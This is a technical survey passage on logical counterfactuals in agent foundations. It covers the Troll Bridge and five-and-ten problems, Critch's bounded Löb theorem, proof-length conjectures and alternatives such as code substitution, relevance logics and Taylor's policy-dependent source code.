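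In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that an agent that reasons "with some looseness" can block the proof, but he finds this unprincipled because tying the agent's beliefs more closely to logic would improve them while making its decisions much worse. There are arguments that common forms of logical induction lead the agent to stop crossing, but none of these posts contains a complete proof.

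### An agent with no logical beliefs

A typical reinforcement learner explores, and it estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. The troll can blow up the bridge when the learner crosses while exploring. If the learner starts out thinking that crossing is bad, it will cross only when it explores, and the explosions will confirm its low estimate.

Demski does not count this as a real case of Troll Bridge, because the learner's behavior depends on its initial estimate. If that estimate is high enough, the learner crosses from the beginning and keeps crossing. The proof makes the logical agents above refuse to cross, however optimistic they were at the start.

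We could make the learner's failure inevitable by having the troll also punish any crossing that a history of safe crossings does not justify. But then no learner could build up such a history, so the troll would punish every learner that crosses. Refusing to cross is a sensible response to this troll, whereas in the original problem it seems that the agent could just cross safely.

### A reasoner with limited time

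A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that the derivation depends on what □ means for an agent that cannot find every proof. If □ means provable in PA, the agent may not know of the proof supposed at line 1. It could then cross because crossing has a high expected utility, so line 5 fails. If □ means that the agent can find a proof, line 5 holds, but the agent can find only finitely many proofs. The commenter thought that Löb's theorem would then not apply, since a system with finitely many theorems cannot contain PA.

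Demski agreed that □ must have the second meaning, but said that a program with a limited search can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, given some further assumptions. He cited a result by the mathematician Andrew Critch.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". He uses a proof system such as PA with binary numerals and abbreviations, so that writing the number k takes only about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem is:

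If ⊢ □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that ⊢ p(k) for all k > k̂.

Here "for all k" is part of what the system proves. It must prove one general statement, not a separate statement for each k.

How fast f must grow depends on how many characters the system needs to prove that a given proof exists. Critch defines a function E such that if φ has a proof of k characters, the system needs at most E(k) characters to prove that φ has such a proof. The limit f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c · lg k) for every constant c. He expects E to be roughly linear for theorem provers whose proofs are easy to check. In that case f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

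The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths. It uses a formula L(k) that amounts to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). As in Löb's proof, the system first derives L(k), here for all large k at once. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters. For large k, the resulting proof of L(k) fits within g(k) characters, so p(k) follows. This length argument replaces necessitation at line 12 of Löb's proof.

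Critch applies the theorem to versions of FairBot with limited searches, which cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. He reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists guessed that they would not cooperate or gave an invalid argument that they would.

The theorem also applies to Troll Bridge. Suppose an agent checks every proof of up to k characters, gives probability 0 to whatever these proofs refute, and otherwise follows the program at the start of this section. Let p(k) be the statement that if this agent crosses, U = −10. If the agent finds a proof of p(k), it can cross only because P(cross) = 0, so p(k) is true. If PA can prove this implication for all large k, then by the theorem it also proves p(k) for all k above some k̂. For large enough k, the proof of p(k) is shorter than k characters, so the agent finds it and stays, even though it checks only finitely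 many proofs.

The objection still holds for agents below the threshold, which may cross and get 10. The theorem does not give the size of k̂. Demski acknowledged that it also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the proof if the agent searches selectively instead of checking every proof up to a certain length. An agent might try to stay below the threshold by thinking less, but Demski doubts this is practical. The Löbian proof is short, and an agent that stops before reaching it may also stop before its other beliefs become reasonable.

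For logical inductors, the dispute is about whether the assumption in Critch's theorem is true. The theorem assumes that if there is a short enough proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. In the modified market of *Passing Troll Bridge*, the agent can disregard such a proof and cross safely, so the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply.

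## Other ways to evaluate an action that will not be taken

In the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, a proof that an action leads to an outcome is a poor guide to what the action would do, and the chicken rule doesn't fully fix this. An agent needs some form of the rule to avoid spurious proofs, but according to *Troll Bridge*, every version of the Troll Bridge argument also depends on some form of it. Demski calls this a catch-22 and thinks the way out may be an entirely different account of what would happen if the agent took an action it doesn't take.

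### Comparing the lengths of proofs

At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ would be true if φ were. He left "much shorter" vague, partly so that a single pair of sentences could serve as a counterexample. Most participants expected to refute the conjecture, but after many failed attempts they began to call it the "trolljecture".

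The conjecture does fairly well on the five-and-ten problem. A spurious proof of A = 10 → U = 0 first proves A ≠ 10, which implies A = 10 → U ≠ 0 just as easily, so it can't make either conditional much easier to prove than the other. The environment's code gives a very short proof that taking the $10 pays 10. But if the environment does a long computation before it pays 10, as in Slepnev's example, both conditionals have the same short spurious proof and the conjecture gives no answer.

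Eisenstat originally invented Troll Bridge as a counterexample to this idea. In his version, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* derives A = 1 → U = 0 as follows. Let X be the sentence "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", and reason in PA + X:

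1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so by its code □(A = 1 → U = 10).
3. PA can verify that such a proof makes the agent take action 1, so □(A = 1).
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(U = 10), and therefore □X.
5. PA is consistent and proves X, so it does not refute X. Therefore PA + X is consistent.

PA + X proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes X and so proves A = 1 → U = 0. It does not prove A = 1 → U ≠ 0, because if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would really give U = 0. But PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to give U = 10.

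Eisenstat also gives a version in which both conditionals have proofs, since the conjecture might have been meant only for such cases. In this version, the agent checks only proofs of up to n characters. The argument above still works, and its length is O(log n), so it grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in n. PA now also proves the correct conditional, A = 1 → U = 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. Every such proof must have more than n characters, because the agent would find any proof within its limit and take action 1. Raising n from a thousand to a million adds only three digits wherever n appears in the misleading proof, but every proof of the correct conditional must then have more than a million characters.

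Eisenstat places the fault in line 2, which goes from the agent's action to the proof that must have caused it. This step is valid, but it goes from effect to cause. When we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we don't usually mean to change what caused the action.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding the fact that PA is consistent. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from some set of axioms. The post gives φ the value

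d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

For example, if the shortest proof of φ has 100 characters and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99. The axioms can be inconsistent as long as deriving a contradiction takes a long time. A mathematician can similarly reason for a while about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but not about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

For Eisenstat's problem, the axioms are PA, Con(PA) and A = 1. These are inconsistent because PA + Con(PA) proves that the agent takes action 2. But U = 10 has a very short proof from the environment's code, while a proof of U = 0 must use Gödel's second theorem. The value assigned to U = 10 is therefore close to 1, which matches the intuitive answer. One commenter noted that mathematicians usually add useful theorems to their stock of known facts, but adding Gödel's theorem here makes the contradiction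 easier to find. Remembering a true theorem can therefore make the agent's prediction worse.

Eisenstat then found another counterexample, for a version that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. Let X now be a statement with no short proof or refutation, such as one about a very distant digit of π. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10. It finds none and takes a different action. But if we assume that it took a, it must have found such a proof, and since PA is sound, a yields 10. This argument is very short and works even if X is false.

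An update to the post accepts that the revived conjecture fails too. A commenter was reluctant to forbid all reasoning from an action to the mathematical facts behind it, because when two agents run related algorithms, working out what one does from what the other does requires some reasoning of this kind. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction. This gives definite answers about impossible situations, but probabilities have to be replaced with a more general kind of value. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* explores a related idea that depends on whether the supposed condition is "closer" to the consequence than to the axioms, but its author got stuck before completing the definition.

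### Cutting the link between an action and its causes

Eisenstat compares the kind of reasoning he wants to surgery on a causal model. In such a model, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. To find out what would happen if someone acted differently, we delete the equation for the action and set the action's value directly. This changes the action's effects but not its causes.

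In Troll Bridge, causal surgery would delete the rule that makes the agent cross when PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA would stay consistent, so the bridge would hold. But arithmetic, unlike a causal model, doesn't specify what causes what. PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, but this equivalence doesn't specify which side causes the other. Eisenstat concluded that logic does not yet have a good analogue of causal surgery.

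Physical choices raise a similar difficulty. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a blog post about work by the philosopher Gallow, considers two intuitions about what would have been true if you had chosen differently: your choice would not have broken a law of nature, and the universe would have started out in the same state. If the laws and the initial state determine your choice, these intuitions appear incompatible. Gallow argues that both can be respected, but the post expresses doubt about this. For an agent that is a program, the code determines the action, so imagining a different action seems to require imagining either different code or a mistake in running the actual code.

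One proposal from an online forum is to use a different code. The agent doesn't ask what would happen if it returned a certain action. Instead, it builds a substitute agent with that action written into its code and asks what the substitute would get:

```
def substitute(agent, situation, action):
  def new_agent(self, s):
    if s == situation:
      return action
    else:
      return agent(new_agent, s)
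  return new_agent
```

The environment takes the agent as an input, so we can run it with any agent, including a substitute that returns the given action in the situation under consideration and otherwise behaves like the original. The argument "self" specifies which program an agent is part of, so the agent makes its other decisions as the substitute.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent compares two substitutes, one that takes the $5 and one that takes the $10. PA proves that the first gets 5 and the second gets 10. If PA is sound, it proves no other payoffs, because each substitute really does take its action. The agent can prove that it won't take the $5, and this doesn't affect its estimate of the payoff for taking the $5, so it needs no chicken rule.

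In Troll Bridge, the statement that the crossing substitute gets 10 is equivalent to Con(PA). PA therefore proves neither that crossing yields 10 nor that it yields −10. A proof-based agent still stays, because it can prove only the payoff for staying, but it no longer predicts an explosion. Demski thought one should expect this. An agent that assigns a 1% probability to PA being inconsistent would value crossing at 9.8, so it would cross.

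Substitution has trouble when the environment contains something similar to the agent but not identical. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may run a program that always gives the same answer as the agent but is written differently. If we replace only exact copies of the agent, the prediction stays the same whatever the substitute does, so taking both boxes looks better. A commenter on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* raised this problem for a similar find-and-replace method, in which changing one algorithm does not change another that depends on the same mathematical facts.

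The proposal has another problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which its author acknowledges. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. A substitute that always cooperates fails this condition, so the opponent defects against it. The agent therefore concludes that cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, and defects. Another reader replied that the method is basically causal decision theory, and might not solve some of the harder problems that proof-based agents were invented to solve.

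A troll can also exploit the substitution. In Demski's story, the troll punishes crossing for a dumb reason, and the substitute crosses only because someone wrote "return cross" into its code. A troll that examined the code could blow up the bridge under the substitute but let through an agent that had concluded crossing was a good idea. In the comments on her post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), the researcher Jessica Taylor calls such special cases "stupid" and says a troll could punish them.

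### Expectations that need not follow proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski writes that he long doubted Eisenstat's causal approach because he did not see how anyone could discover the correct logical causes. He later came to think that Eisenstat did not need to find these causes. Probability theory sets rules for how a person's beliefs must fit together but leaves the starting beliefs open. A theory of counterfactuals could similarly impose a few rules on an agent's expectations and otherwise leave them open.

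The most permissive theory he considers has a basic conditional C(A|B), meaning that A would be true if B were. Its main axiom is

C(A|B) ∧ B → A.

The axiom requires that if B is true, whatever the agent predicted for B is also true. The agent can therefore test a prediction about an action by taking the action. The axiom does not constrain predictions about actions the agent does not take.

This blocks the Troll Bridge argument. Suppose that PA proves cross → U = −10 and that the agent crosses. In the original argument, the agent must have crossed for a dumb reason, because an agent that expected −10 would have stayed. But the agent now acts on its counterfactual expectation, which can still be 10. It may therefore have crossed because it thought crossing was a good idea, in which case the troll does nothing. A proof that crossing is bad no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's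 theorem does not apply.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can expect 10 from taking the $10 even if it has proved that it will take the $5. But the axiom also allows it to expect nothing from the $10, and if it never takes the $10, it never learns otherwise. Demski doesn't want to force such an agent to explore, because an agent that eventually tries everything would press a button that destroys the world. He would prefer it to experiment only when it thinks the information is worth the risk.

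Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive theory, because he thinks a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A conditional expectation is what the agent expects on learning that it has taken an action. Roughly, the agent values a bet on an action's outcome differently before it decides and while it is deciding, so the bookmaker can buy the bet at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. These trades form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to Demski, Eisenstat came to accept this argument.

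This seems to lead back to evidential decision theory, which fails in Troll Bridge. Demski avoids this by requiring the two kinds of expectation to agree in reality but not in every hypothetical case. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10, so the agent would cross and get 10. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and PA does not prove that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation can then stay at 10 in reality, so the bookmaker finds no difference to exploit.

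The example only shows that such an agent is possible, since Demski chose expectations that agree. He wants a theory in which the agent learns them. The agent's counterfactual expectations should approach its conditional ones as it gets good feedback, but a proof that an action leads to an outcome must not be enough to determine what the agent expects from the action. He acknowledges that he has not built such a theory.

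A different troll might blow up the bridge whenever the two kinds of expectation differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish anyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory. Agents who follow that theory do not cross, so no one should cross, and the dilemma disappears.

The agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits is a harder case, because its low conditional expectation for going right has nothing to do with the path. Requiring its conditional and counterfactual expectations to agree would make the counterfactual one wrong too. Demski has pointed out that the amount a bookmaker can win shrinks as the action becomes less likely, so the agent risks little by letting the two expectations differ for an action it almost never takes. How far the Dutch book argument should constrain an agent remains in dispute. MIRI (2021) reports in its newsletter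 that Alex Mennen criticised one of the core arguments behind Demski's view and that Demski replied.

A commenter on Taylor's post suggested a related approach that treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. An agent can then have expectations about an action it is certain not to take. The commenter claimed that an agent similar to an evidential one could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge this way, but did not give a proof.

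### Changing the logic

The five-and-ten argument depends on A ≠ 10 implying A = 10 → U = 0, a feature of the material conditional that many people find odd. Relevance logic rejects such inferences because it requires a proof to use its assumptions. In the argument for φ, nothing about taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 0, so relevance logic would block that step.

Troll Bridge is harder to block in this way. Its derivation uses the assumption that the agent crosses to conclude that PA has proved something, and again to conclude that the troll acts. Neither step is irrelevant in the way the step from A ≠ 10 is. In the 2021 exchange about whether Troll Bridge is well-posed, Demski granted that a very nonstandard logic might solve it. But such a logic would also have to support ordinary reasoning, and he did not see how it could.

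Priest proposes rejecting a step in Löb's proof. Besides modus ponens, he considers rejecting contraction, the rule that goes from A → (A → B) to A → B. Contraction lets a proof use the same assumption twice, as Löb's proof uses □L to reach □L → □C. Without contraction, this proof fails, so the arguments in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge also fail as they stand. But Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would be unprovable as well, and few people have studied arithmetic without contraction. Taylor has also explored counterfactuals in linear logic, which limits how often a proof can use an assumption.

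Priest prefers to give up modus ponens, since some systems without it still prove every arithmetical truth. One critic replied that the proof of this fact itself uses modus ponens, and that such a system contains nothing like mathematicians' ordinary chains of reasoning. Giving up modus ponens is especially damaging for a proof-based agent, which takes an action because it has proved that the action leads to a good outcome. Without modus ponens, it cannot conclude that taking the action will produce that outcome. Priest's systems also prove contradictions. If an agent used one of them, a troll that looked for a contradiction in the agent's logic would find one and blow up the bridge.

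In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach studies agents that reason about their own knowledge and belief, so □ stands for what an agent knows or believes instead of what is provable. Many standard logics of knowledge include positive introspection, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. This is condition 3 with "known" in place of "provable". Together with necessitation, condition 2 and self-referential sentences, it yields Löb's theorem for knowledge. These logics also include the principle that whatever is known is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent would know every sentence, including false ones.

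Ahrenbach keeps the principle that knowledge is true and gives up positive introspection. His two logics also restrict belief. In one, an agent can't believe a statement while believing that it doesn't know the statement. In the other, an agent can't believe a statement while *knowing* that it doesn't know the statement. He leaves open how agents with these logics would play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and doesn't apply them to the five-and-ten problem or Troll Bridge.

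Let K mean "the agent knows", and suppose the agent takes the $5 if it knows φ. Then A = 5 is equivalent to K(A = 5), as in the original problem. Without Löb's theorem, the logic no longer implies that the agent takes the $5, but it doesn't imply that the agent takes the $10 either. The Troll Bridge argument also fails, because it uses both condition 3 and Löb's theorem.

However, giving up positive introspection does not make self-reference safe. Suppose an agent takes the $5 exactly when it knows that it will not, which is a simple form of the chicken rule:

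1. Suppose K(A ≠ 5).
2. Whatever is known is true, so A ≠ 5.
3. By the agent's code, line 1 gives A = 5, which contradicts line 2.
4. Discharge the assumption: ¬K(A ≠ 5).
5. By the agent's code, A ≠ 5.
6. Line 5 is a theorem, so necessitation gives K(A ≠ 5), which contradicts line 4.

This is a version of the paradox of the knower. It uses only necessitation and the principle that knowledge is true, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep these. If the agent can reason about its own code, it must give up one of them as well. PA avoids the contradiction because it does not prove □φ → φ for every φ. An agent that searches for PA proofs can't give up condition 3, since it is a theorem about what PA proves.

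### Accepting the prediction

Another option is to accept the agent's conclusion. Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that we may have to tolerate agents that fail it. He does not expect such cases to be common, but he considers them important because they test whether a theory of counterfactuals is correct.

Eisenstat considered a more principled defence, in which what an untaken action would lead to depends on what the reasoner knows, but he thought it did not fit the example well. On this defence, we know that PA is consistent, so for us the untaken action would yield 10. Someone who can reason only in PA does not know this, so for them it might yield 0. Eisenstat's objection was that someone who lacks information should be unsure what would happen, whereas PA gives a definite answer, as if the agent's action controlled whether PA is consistent.

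Taylor goes further and questions whether there is any fact about what would have happened. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, chooses action X over action Y, and later runs the code and finds that it outputs X. If the robot still thinks it could have chosen Y, it has to imagine a world in which the same code outputs Y. No such world is logically possible, and reasoning about it eventually leads to a contradiction.

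Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. Before choosing, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to compare its options. Once it knows what it did, the conditionals about the other option are trivially true and no longer useful. This is essentially how proof-based agents work. The view explains why their predictions don't have to describe another possible world, but it doesn't prevent spurious proofs. Taylor accepts that the approach probably needs something like the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is therefore a problem for it.

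She also thinks one agent may find it hard to say whether another chose well, because two agents with different information can disagree about which conditionals are useful. Partly for this reason, she came to prefer her second alternative.

### A different action, a different program

Taylor's second alternative is that if the robot had chosen Y, it would have had different source code. She calls this policy-dependent source code, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. No program can carry out two different policies. If the robot had responded to seeing a certain code by choosing Y, that code would not have been its own, so the robot would not have seen it.

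In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent takes the $5 is about its actual code. When the agent considers taking the $10, it imagines having different code, so the proof doesn't determine how much the agent would get by taking the $10. The agent therefore doesn't need the chicken rule. For Troll Bridge, Taylor says the answer depends on which other code the agent imagines. If the agent imagines its own code with a special case for crossing, the troll may have a reason to punish it.

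Changing the code also means changing the past, since the programmers must have written something else. Taylor accepts this. The difference might come from different laws of physics, initial conditions or random events. She thinks these possibilities are at least coherent, unlike a world in which the same code gives a different output.

A commenter on her post objected that a world with a different agent might be different in other ways too. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which has always yielded 10, and right, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, it must consider a program that goes right despite this experience. Such a program might be most likely to exist in an unusual world where going right yields 100. The agent would then go right in the real world and get 5.

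The commenter also described how this could keep happening. Suppose some programs have an exception that makes them go right after N turns if they have gone right at most 1/N of the time, and one in ten of these programs runs in a world with very high rewards. By about N = 10, the agent can expect to find such a program. Whenever the agent has gone right in no more than a tenth of its turns, going right then looks attractive, because it would mean that the agent is that program. The agent may therefore never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The commenter admitted that this argument was loose, since Taylor had not specified exactly how the agent decides.

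Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because we must then imagine that a program which always picks the best option goes right when left is obviously better. She found it easier to imagine that the agent has other goals or does not always pick the best option. She agreed that her approach resembles evidential decision theory, since it treats what kind of agent one is as a consequence of what one does. She also compared the left-right example to the Smoking Lesion problem. The commenter then found her approach more plausible, but still expected it to fail in the repeated choice.
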